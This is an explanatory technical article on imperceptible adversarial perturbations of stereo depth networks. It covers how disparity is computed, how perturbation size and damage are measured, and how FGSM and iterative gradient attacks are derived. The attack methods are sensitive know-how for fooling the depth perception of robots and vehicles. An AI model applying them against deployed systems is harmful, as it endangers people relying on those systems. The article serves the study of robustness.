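# Imperceptible adversarial perturbations of stereo matching networks

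## How does a stereo network get depth from two images?

Stereo matching computes distance from two photographs of a scene, taken at the same moment by two side-by-side cameras. A nearby object shifts more between the two pictures than a distant one, so the size of the shift gives the distance. Robots, self-driving cars and phone cameras use the method. Engineers designed the matching algorithms by hand for about twenty-five years, until neural networks took over in the late 2010s.

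An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a stereo network's input, computed to make its output wrong. The change can be too faint for a person to notice and still alter the network's depth estimates across the whole scene. As far as Wong, Mundhra and Soatto (2020) knew, their paper *Stereopagnosia* was the first to report this effect for stereo networks.

### From shift to distance

Before matching, software warps the two images so that they look as if two perfectly parallel cameras had taken them. The aligned images are called a stereo pair. Each point in the scene lies on the same row in both images, so the network only has to search one row of the right image to match a left pixel.

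Chang and Chen (2018), in *Pyramid Stereo Matching Network*, give the standard definitions. If a point sits at (x, y) in the left image and at (x − d, y) in the right, its disparity is d pixels, and its depth is

depth = f × B / d

where f is the focal length of the cameras, in pixels, and B is the baseline, the distance between the two camera centres. A disparity map holds one value of d for every pixel of the left image.

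For example, if the baseline is 54 centimetres, as on the recording car in Geiger, Lenz and Urtasun's *Are we ready for Autonomous Driving?*, and the focal length is a round 700 pixels, then f × B is 378 pixel-metres. A point with a disparity of 42 pixels is 9 metres away, and one with a disparity of 7 pixels is 54 metres away. If the network underestimates both disparities by one pixel, it places the near point at 9.2 metres and the far point at 63 metres. In general, an error of δ pixels shifts a point at depth Z by roughly Z² × δ / (f × B), so the depth error from the same disparity error grows roughly with the square of the distance.

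### The four stages of a network

The first neural networks for stereo matching only scored how similar two small image patches were, and conventional algorithms did the rest (Tosi, Bartolomei and Poggi, 2024, *A Survey on Deep Stereo Matching in the Twenties*). Kendall, Martirosyan and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-End Learning of Geometry and Context for Deep Stereo Regression*, rebuilt every step of the conventional method as a network layer, so that training could adjust all the steps together. Their network, GC-Net, introduced a four-stage layout that many later designs keep.

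The first stage is feature extraction. A convolutional network slides small learned filters over each image and produces a coarser grid with a list of numbers, called a feature vector, at every position. In Chang and Chen's network, the grid has a quarter of the image's height and width, and each vector has 32 numbers. The left and right images go through the same filters, so a given pattern gets the same feature vector in either image. Each vector depends on some of the surrounding image, which makes it less ambiguous than a raw colour.

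Next the network builds a cost volume, a table of how well each left position matches the right image at each candidate disparity. One way to fill it is correlation. Xu and Zhang (2020), in *AANet*, write the entry for candidate d at row h and column w as

C(d, h, w) = (1/N) × ⟨F_left(h, w), F_right(h, w − d)⟩

which is the inner product of the two feature vectors, divided by their length N. Similar vectors give a large value. The other way is to stack: the network places the left vector and the shifted right vector next to each other, makes no comparison, and leaves it to later layers to work out what a match looks like. Kendall and colleagues preferred stacking because an inner product keeps only the relation between the two vectors. A stacked table still contains what each vector says about its own image (that this is a car, say), and later layers can use it. The price is size. For an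 image of 376 by 1,240 pixels and the usual limit of 192 pixels of disparity, the stacked table in Chang and Chen's design has about 90 million entries.

Single entries in this table are unreliable, so the third stage, cost aggregation, combines each with its neighbours. Networks with stacked features do this with 3D convolutions, which are filters that span height, width and disparity. GC-Net runs them on progressively coarser copies of the table, down to 1/32 of the image's resolution, so that information from a wide area can influence the disparity estimate at each pixel.

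The last stage, disparity regression, turns the costs at each pixel into one number. Simply picking the cheapest candidate would give whole pixels only, and training could not work through that choice, because it has no usable gradient. Kendall and colleagues take an average instead:

d̂ = Σ d × σ(−c_d), summed over all candidates d from 0 to the maximum

Here c_d is the cost of candidate d, and σ is the softmax function, which converts the costs into probabilities that add up to 1 and gives the lowest cost the highest probability. If the table holds similarities instead of costs, the formula has no minus sign. The result can fall between whole pixels, and every step from the image to the output is now differentiable.

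A known weakness of the average is that it includes every candidate, even bad ones. Suppose the network gives a pixel a 90% probability of having a disparity of 10 pixels and a 10% probability of 110. The output is 20 pixels, which with the cameras above puts the point at 18.9 metres instead of 37.8, although the most probable candidate was right. Kendall and colleagues rely on training to produce a single sharp peak at each pixel, which it mostly does on ordinary images.

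### What the images settle and what training fills in

Wong and colleagues argue that much of the image can be matched without learning. A surface patch matches only one position on the right-hand row if both cameras can see it, the light is steady, and the surface is smooth, distinctively textured, and matt enough to look equally bright from both positions. Its depth then follows from the formula, without any knowledge of other scenes.

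In some regions, the two images do not contain enough information to determine depth. On a clear sky or a bare stretch of road, one position along the row looks like the next, so the cost curve is flat and any disparity fits equally well. Where a near object hides part of the background from one camera, the hidden part has no match in that camera's image. Reflections on shiny surfaces do match well, but at the wrong depth. In an example from Kendall and colleagues, a method that compares only local appearance will probably get the depth of a car's windscreen wrong, while a network that has learned what cars look like can infer it from the surrounding bodywork. In all these regions, the output comes from what the network learned in training about how scenes are usually laid out.

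This division in the images is a reason to expect stereo to be hard to attack, at least on textured surfaces, but it doesn't guarantee that a network will be. A network sends every pixel through the same learned layers, and nothing in its design forces the output to follow the evidence where the evidence is good.

### The networks under attack

Wong and colleagues chose three networks that differ in how they compare the two images. PSMNet, by Chang and Chen, averages features over windows of four sizes to take in context, stacks the features, and aggregates them with three 3D networks in a row. It has no explicit matching step, which would directly score how similar the left and right features are.

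*DeepPruner* (Duggal, Wang and colleagues, 2019) keeps that general plan but first narrows the range of disparities to search. It uses a procedure called PatchMatch, which draws a few candidate disparities at random for each pixel, passes them on to neighbouring pixels, scores them by inner product and keeps the best. The network uses these to predict a narrow range for each pixel and builds a cost volume for that range only, with less than a tenth of the usual number of candidates.

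AANet, by Xu and Zhang, builds its cost volume by correlation at three scales and uses no 3D convolutions. It aggregates the matching costs with deformable convolutions, which are filters whose sampling points move to learned positions. At the edge of an object, these filters can sample points that share the object's disparity and leave out the background. AANet takes 62 milliseconds per image pair, compared with 410 for PSMNet.

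These designs were current in 2020 and were still used to test attacks several years later. *Left-right Discrepancy for Adversarial Attack on Stereo Networks* (2024) reports attacks on AANet, DeepPruner and a newer network, CREStereo. By then, stereo matching had developed in several new directions.

One was attention, the mechanism behind language models. *Revisiting Stereo Depth Estimation From a Sequence-to-Sequence Perspective with Transformers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced STTR, which compares every pixel in a row of the left image with the pixels in the matching row of the right image, so it needs no upper limit on disparity. (With the cameras in the example, a limit of 192 pixels rules out anything closer than about 2 metres.) STTR also discourages matching two left pixels to the same right pixel, and it marks hidden regions. Its first estimate averages only over a window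 three pixels wide around the best match, which avoids the error from distant candidates described above.

RAFT-Stereo adapted recurrent refinement from motion estimation. The network starts with a rough disparity map and corrects it repeatedly. *Practical Stereo Matching via Cascaded Recurrent Network with Adaptive Correlation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents CREStereo, which starts with a map of all zeros at a sixteenth of the image's resolution. For each correction, the network computes correlations at nine positions near the current estimate, with learned offsets. It alternates between searching along the row and searching within a small square, because the two cameras of a phone rarely line up exactly.

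Current networks aim to be accurate on scenes unlike any in their training data. Wen, Trepte and colleagues (2025) trained one such network, FoundationStereo, on a million synthetic stereo pairs. It borrows features from Depth Anything V2, a network that estimates depth from a single photograph. Its cost volume contains both correlations and stacked features. It computes an initial disparity map by taking the probability-weighted average, then refines the map recurrently. It combines explicit matching with far more learned expectations than PSMNet had, which could make it more or less robust. It is also slow, taking 496 milliseconds according to *WAVE-Stereo* (2026), which presents one of several lighter designs. *Lite Any Stereo V2* (2026) likewise identifies the computation required by the extra single-image network as the main drawback of this approach.

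Even these networks can fail when no attacker is involved. With parallel cameras every disparity is positive, but 3D filmmakers shift the two views so that distant objects have negative disparities. *Disparity Has a Sign* (2026) reports that FoundationStereo's average error rose from 2.24 to 75.33 pixels when the same scenes were shifted this way. Retraining only the decoder, with the matching features frozen, largely fixed the problem in all six networks in the study. The features were already good enough, but the later layers had learned to assume that disparity is always positive, as it was in the training data.

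### The images they are tested on

Most attack experiments use KITTI, a collection of street scenes from cameras on a car. The 2012 edition, by Geiger and colleagues, has 194 training and 195 test pairs of static scenes. A laser scanner on the roof measured the true distances. The team merged eleven successive scans and removed windows and fences by hand, which left values for about half the pixels. The 2015 edition has 200 training and 200 test scenes and includes moving objects. To get true disparities for these objects, people fitted 3D car models to the laser points, a process that KITTI's *Scene Flow Evaluation 2015* describes as semi-automatic.

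The laser measures only up to a certain distance and height, so most of the sky has no ground-truth value. The usual scores therefore exclude errors there.

A few hundred pairs are too few to train a large network from scratch. In *A Large Dataset to Train Convolutional Networks for Disparity, Optical Flow*, Mayer, Ilg and colleagues (2015) used animation software to render over 35,000 stereo pairs, now known together as Scene Flow. The largest part, FlyingThings3D, shows everyday objects moving along random paths in front of random backgrounds. A smaller part, Driving, imitates KITTI, and a third comes from an animated short film. The images don't look much like photographs, but every pixel has an exact disparity. Before 2025, researchers usually trained networks on Scene Flow, then fine-tuned them on KITTI.

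Wong and colleagues attacked networks on KITTI image pairs held back from training, 40 from the 2015 edition and 34 from the 2012 edition. To reduce computation, they shrank the images to about 256 by 640 pixels, which roughly halved every disparity.

### The vocabulary of attacks

Write the network as a function f that takes a left image x_L and a right image x_R. An attack in the manner of Wong and colleagues looks for two arrays of small numbers, v_L and v_R, each the size of an image, such that

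f(x_L + v_L, x_R + v_R)

is far from the correct disparity map, while no single number in either array exceeds a fixed limit, the budget. Because the arrays are added to the pixel values, the perturbation is called additive. It differs from a printed patch, which covers part of the scene and is plain to see. It also differs from noise: Wong and colleagues added random values of the same size, and the error of all three networks stayed about where it was. The harm depends on how the numbers are arranged.

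To find a harmful perturbation, the attacker needs to know how each pixel value affects the output. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network, including its weights, and can easily compute the gradient of the error with respect to every pixel, using the same calculation that trained the network. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access but may compute the perturbation on another network and apply it to the target, hoping the effect carries over, which researchers call transfer. The other network need not be a stereo network, and *Left-right Discrepancy for Adversarial Attack on Stereo Networks* uses one from other vision tasks.

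## How are the size of a perturbation and its damage measured?

At the image size Wong and colleagues used, a perturbation of one stereo pair consists of 983,040 numbers: 256 × 640 pixels, three colours and two views. A norm reduces all these numbers to a single size. Attack papers use three norms:

- The maximum norm, written L-infinity, is the largest absolute value among the numbers.
- The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values.
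- The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squares.

L1 and L2 grow with the number of pixels, so they are hard to compare between images of different sizes. Dividing L1 by the number of values gives the mean change, and dividing L2 by the square root of that number gives the root-mean-square change. If a perturbation changes every value by 0.02, the maximum, mean and root-mean-square changes are all 0.02. If it changes only one value in a hundred by 0.02, the maximum is still 0.02, but the root-mean-square change is 0.002 and the mean change is 0.0002.

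Wong and colleagues limit the maximum norm of the perturbation to each view separately, which amounts to one limit for the whole pair. With L1 or L2, separate and joint limits differ, because a joint limit lets an attacker put most of the change into one image.

### Budgets in grey levels

Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so multiplying a budget by 255 gives its size in grey levels. Wong and colleagues used four budgets from 0.002 to 0.02, and *Stereoscopic Universal Perturbations across Different Architectures and Datasets* (Berger, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) used the same four. *Revisiting Non-Parametric Matching Cost Volumes for Robust and Generalizable Stereo Matching* (Cheng, Wu and Healey, 2022) allowed 0.03 and 0.06, and the robustness benchmark DispBench (Agnihotri, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) allows 8/255.

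| Budget | Grey levels | A full-budget change after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.51 | 1 |
| 0.005 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 3 |
| 0.02 | 5.1 | 5 |
| 0.03 | 7.7 | 8 |
| 8/255 (0.031) | 8 | 8 |
| 0.06 | 15.3 | 15 |

The largest of these budgets is thirty times the smallest, so saying that a network "fails under imperceptible perturbations" means little without stating the budget.

An 8-bit image cannot store a change of half a grey level, which is the smallest budget. If a clean colour value is 100, adding 0.51 gives 100.51, which rounds to 101, so the change almost doubles. Adding 0.49 gives a value that rounds back to 100, which removes the change.

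The effect of rounding depends on how an attack spreads its changes. A one-step attack moves practically every colour value up or down by the full budget, in the same pattern at every budget. Changes of 0.002 and 0.005 both round to one grey level, so attacks with these two budgets would produce identical image files. An iterative attack builds the perturbation from many small steps. At a budget of 0.002, Wong and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.00005, or about 0.013 grey levels each. Rounding erases a change unless all 40 steps push the value in the same direction, because otherwise the change stays below half a grey level.

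Wong and colleagues do not describe a rounding step, so their results at a budget of 0.002 are best read as results for software that passes unrounded numbers to the network. At 0.02, rounding matters little because it shifts a value by at most a tenth of the budget.

### Two attacks with one budget

A budget limits only the largest change, so perturbations with the same budget can differ a lot in total size. Wong and colleagues attacked PSMNet with a one-step attack and an iterative attack, both at a budget of 0.02. The one-step attack made 97.33% of the scored pixels wrong, with an L1 size of about 0.057 for each view. The iterative attack made 100% wrong, with L1 sizes of 0.0213 for the left view and 0.0196 for the right. The iterative attack therefore did slightly more damage with well under half the total change, although both perturbations had the same maximum norm.

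These L1 figures can't be plain sums, because changing all 491,520 values in one view by 0.02 would give a sum of 9,830. Wong and colleagues do not say what they averaged, but each figure is probably the sum of the changes to a pixel's three colour values, averaged over all pixels. A one-step attack changes each colour value by 0.02, which adds up to 0.06 per pixel, and the reported figure is 0.057. The small shortfall may come from values that were already close to black or white and could not move the full distance. If this inference is right, the average colour value changed by 4.8 grey levels in the one-step attack and by about 1.7 in the iterative one.

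Anyone comparing attacks should report a mean or root-mean-square size as well as the budget, because the two perturbations look equally large by budget alone.

### What does "imperceptible" rest on?

Researchers can support a claim that people cannot see a perturbation by citing its norm, a computed measure of visual similarity, or tests with people.

A norm is the weakest basis for judging whether a perturbation is visible, because it ignores where in the image the changes fall. People notice faint noise far more easily on a clear sky than in foliage. SSIM (structural similarity), a widely used measure, partly accounts for this. It compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images within small windows and gives 1 when they are identical. If every pixel is randomly raised or lowered by 5.1 grey levels, the maximum norm is 0.02 in any patch. SSIM with its standard constants falls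 to about 0.69 in a perfectly flat patch, but stays at about 0.99 in a patch whose brightness varies with a standard deviation of 30 grey levels.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes both images through a neural network and measures how far apart their features are, with weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity. It usually matches those judgements better than SSIM, but adversarial perturbations can distort its score because it relies on a neural network.

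The direct test of whether a perturbation is imperceptible is to show viewers a clean and a perturbed image in random order and ask which is which. If they are right about half the time, they are guessing. The result depends on the screen, the viewing distance and whether viewers may zoom in or switch between the two images, so a study has to state these conditions.

The stereo papers mostly measure perturbations only by their norm. Wong and colleagues set the budget to keep the perturbations invisible and print example images. They judge that going from 0.005 to 0.01 does not make the perturbations visible, and that at 0.02 the iterative attack is harder to see than the one-step attack. Cheng and colleagues state that two images look identical below a certain threshold, and then use budgets of up to 15 grey levels. *Left-right Discrepancy for Adversarial Attack on Stereo Networks* also describes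 its noise as imperceptible and limits it by the maximum norm. None of the three reports SSIM, LPIPS or a test with viewers. This omission probably doesn't matter at half a grey level, which hardly any screen could display, but it does matter at 5 grey levels on a smooth sky, and a claim that 15 grey levels are imperceptible needs evidence.

An experiment by Wong and colleagues incidentally shows that a perturbation's visibility depends on the image content as well as on its size. They added a perturbation made for one video frame, unchanged, to the next frame, in which the edges of objects had moved. Perturbations tend to gather around edges, so the researchers chose the smallest budget for this test to keep the mismatch from becoming visible.

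### Scoring the disparity map

Every common damage score starts from the absolute disparity error at a pixel:

δ = |predicted disparity − true disparity|

The end-point error, EPE, is the mean of δ over the scored pixels. Some papers also give the root-mean-square error, which puts more weight on large errors. Bad-N is the share of scored pixels with δ greater than N pixels, so Bad 1.0 counts every error above one pixel. D1, the official KITTI score, has two conditions. A pixel is wrong if

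δ > 3 pixels and δ / true disparity > 5%

If the true disparity is 40 pixels and the prediction is 43.5, the error is 3.5 pixels, or 8.75%. This exceeds both the 3-pixel and 5% thresholds, so the pixel counts as wrong. If the true disparity is 80 pixels and the prediction is 83.5, the error is again 3.5 pixels but only 4.4%, so the pixel counts as right. Bad 3.0 would count both pixels as wrong. For a pixel to count as wrong, its error must exceed 3 pixels when the true disparity is below 60 pixels, and 5% of the true disparity when it is above 60.

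D1 allows larger depth errors for distant points than for nearby ones. With the cameras from the earlier example, a point at 54 metres has a disparity of 7 pixels. A prediction of 4.1 pixels places it at 92 metres and still counts as correct. For a nearby point with a disparity of 80 pixels, the allowed error of 4 pixels corresponds to a depth error of about a quarter of a metre.

D1 also stops being informative once most pixels are wrong, because it cannot exceed 100%. *Left-right Discrepancy for Adversarial Attack on Stereo Networks* reports two iterative attacks on AANet with KITTI 2015 images. The standard attack gave a D1 error of 82.77% and an EPE of 48.36 pixels. A stronger attack, which also drives the left and right features apart, raised D1 by a fifth, to 99.47%, but more than tripled EPE, to 163.69 pixels. The same table also lists a D1 of 82.77% for CREStereo under the standard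 attack, with an EPE of only 26.43 pixels, so one of the two D1 entries may be a copying error.

EPE also has a ceiling, though a higher one. In the same study, the standard iterative attack on DeepPruner reached a D1 error of 100% and an EPE of 179.13 pixels, and the stronger attack reached 179.34. The usual disparity limit is 192 pixels, so the error could hardly have risen further. The root-mean-square error under the standard attack was 179.38 pixels, almost the same as the mean, which is only possible if the error was nearly equal everywhere. The network probably gave almost every pixel a disparity close to its upper limit. The study attributes the similar results of the two attacks to DeepPruner's vulnerability. Testing on this network at this budget therefore cannot show which attack is stronger.

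Below the ceiling, D1 and EPE can still rank attacks differently. Two examples come from one-step attacks in the same study:

| Network | Attack | EPE (pixels) | D1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPruner | standard | 4.59 | 56.76 |
| DeepPruner | with feature term | 5.89 | 51.62 |
| CREStereo | standard | 1.66 | 7.80 |
| CREStereo | with feature term | 1.70 | 14.33 |

On DeepPruner, the added term reduced the number of wrong pixels but increased the average error. On CREStereo, it nearly doubled the number of wrong pixels but barely changed the average error, presumably because many errors rose from just under 3 pixels to just over.

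Cheng and colleagues usefully report EPE, Bad 1.0 and Bad 3.0 together. Under an attack with a budget of 0.03, PSMNet and GANet, another network that uses 3D aggregation, had similar Bad 1.0 scores (92.75% and 89.48%) but very different EPEs (91.08 and 23.75 pixels). A robot might cope better with the smaller error, or it might crash either way. We can't tell which from an average in pixels, because the effect in metres also depends on each point's distance and on whether it appears too near or too far.

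### Which pixels count, and at what image size?

All these scores cover only pixels with a known true disparity, so on KITTI they leave out most of the sky. In an example from Wong and colleagues, the damage from a one-step attack on PSMNet at a budget of 0.002 is concentrated in the top left corner, where the laser has few measurements. The scores therefore miss some damage that is obvious in the pictures. Pixels without a measurement also contribute nothing to the gradient when an attacker maximises the error against the laser measurements.

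The choice of test images and scored regions can change the measured error more than a small attack does. For PSMNet on clean images, Wong and colleagues report a D1 error of 3.27%, while Cheng and colleagues report a Bad 3.0 error of 0.16%, even though Bad 3.0 is the stricter measure. Cheng and colleagues tested on all 200 KITTI 2015 training pairs because the networks had different training splits, so each network had already trained on many of the images. They also left out regions hidden from one camera, which are the hardest to get right. An attacked score is therefore only meaningful when compared with the clean score from the same set-up.

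Shrinking the images makes a fixed pixel threshold more lenient. At the reduced size that Wong and colleagues and Berger and colleagues used, a threshold of 3 pixels corresponds to 5.8 pixels in the original image. The point at 54 metres has a disparity of only 3.6 pixels at this size, so any prediction between 0.6 and 6.6 pixels counts as correct, which covers distances from about 30 to about 320 metres.

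The looser threshold should lower the error, but Wong and colleagues reported slightly higher clean errors than the published ones. The smaller images contain less detail, and because the width shrank more than the height, everything in them looks about a quarter narrower than in the images used to train the networks. Resizing also leaves the attacker with about a third as many values to change, and the resulting perturbation fits the resized image, not the original camera image. It is hard to say in which direction this biases the results. EPE figures from different papers are comparable only if the image sizes match.

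### Ground truth or the clean prediction?

Damage can mean the distance from the network's prediction for the perturbed images to either the true disparity or its prediction for the clean images. Wong et al. and Agnihotri et al. use the true disparity.

*A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow* (Schmalfuss, Scholze and Bruhn, 2022) argues for measuring damage against the clean prediction. Optical flow is the apparent motion of each pixel between two video frames, and is closely related to disparity. One reason given is that a comparison with ground truth mixes accuracy with robustness. A poor network that always gives the same wrong answer is robust, but its error against ground truth would not show that. The other reason is that altered images have an altered ground truth, which nobody knows. This seems a weak reason for stereo when the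 change is faint, because the scene has not moved and the correct disparity map is the same.

If both scores average over the same pixels, they can differ by at most the network's clean EPE. For AANet under the standard iterative attack, the clean EPE is 0.42 pixels and the attacked EPE is 48.36, so the choice of score hardly matters. For CREStereo under the standard one-step attack, the clean EPE is 0.61 and the attacked EPE is 1.66, so the output may have moved by anywhere from 1.05 to 2.27 pixels. For weak attacks and robust networks, a paper should give both scores.

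The attacker faces the same choice of reference when computing the perturbation. Using the clean prediction requires no laser measurements and covers every pixel, including the sky. But the perturbation is zero before the first step, so the attacked output equals the reference and there is no error to increase. Berger and colleagues, who computed perturbations from about 47,000 KITTI image pairs, avoided this problem by adding a little random noise to the reference.

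### Fixing the budget or fixing the damage

All the stereo studies above fix a budget and report the resulting error. One can instead fix a level of damage and search for the smallest perturbation that causes it. Early attacks on image classifiers did this, searching for the perturbation δ with the smallest L2 norm that makes the classifier give the image x + δ a chosen wrong label. A classifier either gives that label or doesn't, so the search has a natural end point.

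A disparity map has no such point. Schmalfuss and colleagues add that forcing a flow network to output one specific map would take much larger perturbations, and that it is unclear whether the network can produce that map at all. They conclude that the attacker should limit the perturbation's size and do as much damage as possible within that limit.

That is a fair argument against demanding an exact output, but it doesn't rule out a threshold such as "half of the scored pixels are wrong". A study could then report the smallest budget that reaches the threshold for each stereo pair. This number would not saturate, and it would be easy to interpret in grey levels. Wong and colleagues needed about 30 seconds for an iterative attack on one pair, so eight rounds of halving the interval between 0 and 0.02 would take four minutes and find the budget to within 0.0001, provided that error always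 increases with budget. However, the threshold is arbitrary, and a better attack may reach it with a smaller perturbation.

Schmalfuss and colleagues built their own attack, PCFA, around an L2 limit. It looks for perturbations of two frames that bring the network's output as close as possible to a target, subject to

‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε₂ × √(2 × I × C)

where δ contains the perturbations of both frames, I is the number of pixels per frame and C the number of colour channels. The square root makes ε₂ a root-mean-square change per colour value, so it means the same thing at any image size. PCFA adds a heavy penalty to the objective whenever the perturbation exceeds the limit, and a general-purpose optimiser does the rest. To keep colours valid, it optimises an unrestricted variable w and computes the perturbed image as (tanh(w) + 1) / 2, which always lies between 0 and 1.

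PCFA was tested on RAFT, the motion network from which RAFT-Stereo descends, with "no motion anywhere" as the target output. On KITTI images, RAFT's output before the attack was on average about 32 pixels from this target. With ε₂ = 0.005, or 1.3 grey levels, PCFA reduced the distance to 3.54 pixels. Across five flow networks and every perturbation size tested, PCFA came closer to the target than the iterative attack with a maximum-norm budget when their perturbations had the same average size. So results from maximum-norm attacks can understate how much damage a given average change can do.

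An L2 limit does not guarantee invisibility either. If PCFA confined its perturbation to 1% of the colour values, each could change by 13 grey levels at the same ε₂. For stereo, reporting both the L2 size and the maximum norm would describe a perturbation more fully than reporting either one alone.

### Guarantees

The error measured under an attack is a lower bound on the worst case, because a better attack may do more damage at the same budget. A certificate gives an upper bound by proving that no perturbation up to a given size can move the output by more than a given amount.

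One way to obtain a certificate is to use the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in its input. Schmalfuss and colleagues note that computing it exactly for a neural network is NP-hard. They add that attacks give lower bounds, while upper bounds require analyzing each architecture, which is difficult for networks as varied as those for optical flow. Stereo networks vary just as much, so the same difficulty applies to them.

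Randomised smoothing avoids that analysis. It replaces the network f with its average output over many noisy copies of the input, g(x) = average of f(x + noise), where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Averaging makes g change slowly. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, derive certificates of this kind for networks that output a number instead of a label. In the simplest version, the smoothed prediction moves by less than a tolerance τ for every perturbation with an L2 norm below

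R = σ × √(ln(1 + τ² / V))

where V is the variance of the network's output under the noise. Bringing in the gradient of the smoothed prediction gives a larger certified R. The guarantee concerns stability, not accuracy: if the clean prediction is wrong, it is only guaranteed to stay about as wrong.

Zhang and Frank tested their certificates on predicting the rotation angle of handwritten digits, a task with tiny images and one output number. Suppose, generously, that a stereo network has noise of 0.1 (about 25 grey levels), a tolerance of 3 pixels, and a variance of 1 at one output pixel. The certified radius R is then 0.15. But changing every value of a 256 by 640 stereo pair by 0.002, the smallest budget in the stereo papers, gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of 1.98, about thirteen times R. Smoothing is also slow. At PSMNet's 410 milliseconds per pair, processing a thousand noisy copies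 would take almost seven minutes.

Nobody appears to have published a certificate for a stereo network, and Agnihotri and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no one could yet guarantee the reliability of disparity networks. The closest success is in semantic segmentation, where a network gives every pixel a label such as road, car or person. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) presents networks whose Lipschitz constant is limited by design. They yield L2 certificates for street images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels in less than a tenth of a second, so certification is possible for large images with an output at every pixel. A stereo version would need the same limit on every stage from the features to the disparity regression, and it would have to guarantee a maximum change in disparity, in pixels, instead of an unchanged label.

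## How are the perturbations computed?

In training, the images stay fixed and the weights change so that the error falls. In an attack, the weights stay fixed and the images change so that the error rises. The attacker looks for the arrays v_L and v_R that maximise

ℓ(f(x_L + v_L, x_R + v_R), y)

while every number in both arrays stays between −ε and ε. Here y is the reference disparity map, ε is the budget, and ℓ is the loss, a single number that measures how far the output is from y. The perturbed colour values must also stay between 0 and 1. An attacker who can alter only one camera's image fixes the other array at zero, which Wong and colleagues found less effective but often still damaging. Nothing in the problem ties the two arrays together, so a spot on a wall may become brighter in one view and darker in the other.

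The attacker can't maximise D1 directly. D1 counts wrong pixels, and a tiny change to the input almost never changes that count, so the gradient of D1 is zero nearly everywhere. Wong and colleagues instead maximise the network's loss function. Chang and Chen trained PSMNet with the smooth L1 loss, which is e²/2 for a disparity error e of less than one pixel and |e| − 1/2 for a larger one. The loss is averaged over the pixels with known disparity.

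An attack can also target an earlier stage of the network. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) describes attacks on each of the four stages, from feature extraction to the final disparity, though the patches are visible. The feature term in *Left-right Discrepancy for Adversarial Attack on Stereo Networks* targets feature extraction.

No practical method finds the exact maximum for a network of this size. The methods below all start from some perturbation and follow the gradient uphill.

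### One step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy devised the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) for image classifiers in 2014, and Wong and colleagues adapted it to stereo. The network first computes a disparity map and its loss. A backward pass through the layers then gives the slope of the loss with respect to every colour value in both images. White-box access matters most at this step. Without it, an attacker could estimate the slopes by changing one colour value at a time and running the network again, but at PSMNet's 410 milliseconds per run, doing this for all 983,040 values of one reduced stereo pair would take more than four and a half days.

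For small enough changes, the loss is nearly linear:

ℓ(x + v) ≈ ℓ(x) + Σ g_i × v_i

where g_i is the slope for colour value i and v_i is the change to it. Each term in the sum is largest when v_i has the same sign as g_i and is as big as the budget allows. This gives the FGSM perturbation:

v_L = ε × sign(∇_L ℓ)  and  v_R = ε × sign(∇_R ℓ)

where ∇_L ℓ and ∇_R ℓ are the gradients for the left and right images, and the sign function returns +1 or −1 for each entry. The predicted rise in the loss is ε × Σ |g_i|.

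FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient component, so a colour value with almost no influence on the loss changes by as much as one with a large influence. The maximum norm measures only the largest change, so changing the less influential values by the same amount doesn't increase it. If the L2 norm were limited instead, every change would count towards the limit, and the best single step would be proportional to the gradient.

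### Why a small change can add up

Suppose that some score inside a network depends on an 11 × 11 window of one image. The window has 363 colour values, and suppose that the score has a slope of 0.5 in each of them, some positive and some negative. At a budget of 0.02, the sign perturbation moves the score by

363 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 3.63

because every change pushes in the same direction. Uniform noise between −0.02 and 0.02 has a standard deviation of 0.02/√3, or about 0.0115, for each value. Most of the random pushes cancel, so the standard deviation of the score grows only with the square root of their number:

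√363 × 0.5 × 0.0115 ≈ 0.11

The sign perturbation is 33 times as effective as uniform noise with the same budget, partly because uniform noise rarely uses the full budget. If every value instead moved by exactly 0.02 in a random direction, the sign perturbation would still be 19 times as effective. For a window with n colour values, the ratio for uniform noise is √(3n), so the attacker's advantage grows with the size of the window.

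This explains why random noise barely changed the error when Wong and colleagues tested it. They used uniform noise, and Gaussian noise whose standard deviation was a quarter of the budget. In the example, the Gaussian noise would be 76 times weaker than the sign perturbation.

A shift of 3.63 is large if the score is a matching cost. The softmax function at the end of the network turns a difference in cost into a ratio of probabilities, so lowering one candidate's cost by 3.63 multiplies its odds by e^3.63, or about 38. The earlier pixel has a 90% probability of a disparity of 10 pixels and a 10% probability of 110. Lowering the wrong candidate's cost by 3.63 raises its probability to 81% and the output from 20 to 91 pixels. Lowering it by 0.11, as typical noise might, raises the output only to 21.

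The linear picture leaves out several things:

- Slopes in a real network are unequal, and many are close to zero.
- The same colour values feed many scores, and a change that moves one score the right way may move another the wrong way.
- A value that is already black or white can move in only one direction.
- The slopes themselves change as the image changes, so a direction that was best at the clean image may be poor by the time the perturbation reaches its full size.

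Taking many smaller steps can raise the error more than FGSM's single step, which would maximize the loss exactly if the loss were linear over the whole budget. At a budget of 0.02, Wong and colleagues' one-step attack gave AANet a D1 error of 42.09%, while 40 smaller steps gave it about 87%.

### Many small steps

Iterative FGSM, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio introduced for classifiers, recomputes the gradient after every small move. The perturbation starts at zero, and each step adds to it. For either view:

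v(n+1) = clip(v(n) + α × sign(g(n+1)), −ε, ε)

Here g(n+1) is the gradient of the loss at the images perturbed by v(n), α is the step size, and the clip function sets any value outside the budget to the nearest limit. Each step updates the perturbations for both views, using gradients from the same backward pass.

The formula printed in *Stereopagnosia* omits v(n), the perturbation accumulated so far, from the clip function. Under this formula, each step would replace the previous one, and the final perturbation would be no larger than a single step. The paper's text describes the steps as accumulating, and the program almost certainly did accumulate them. Without accumulation, a step of 0.002 would change a pixel's three colour values by at most 0.006 in total, but the reported L1 size for the left view is 0.0213. An attack reimplemented from the printed formula will be far weaker than the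 reported one.

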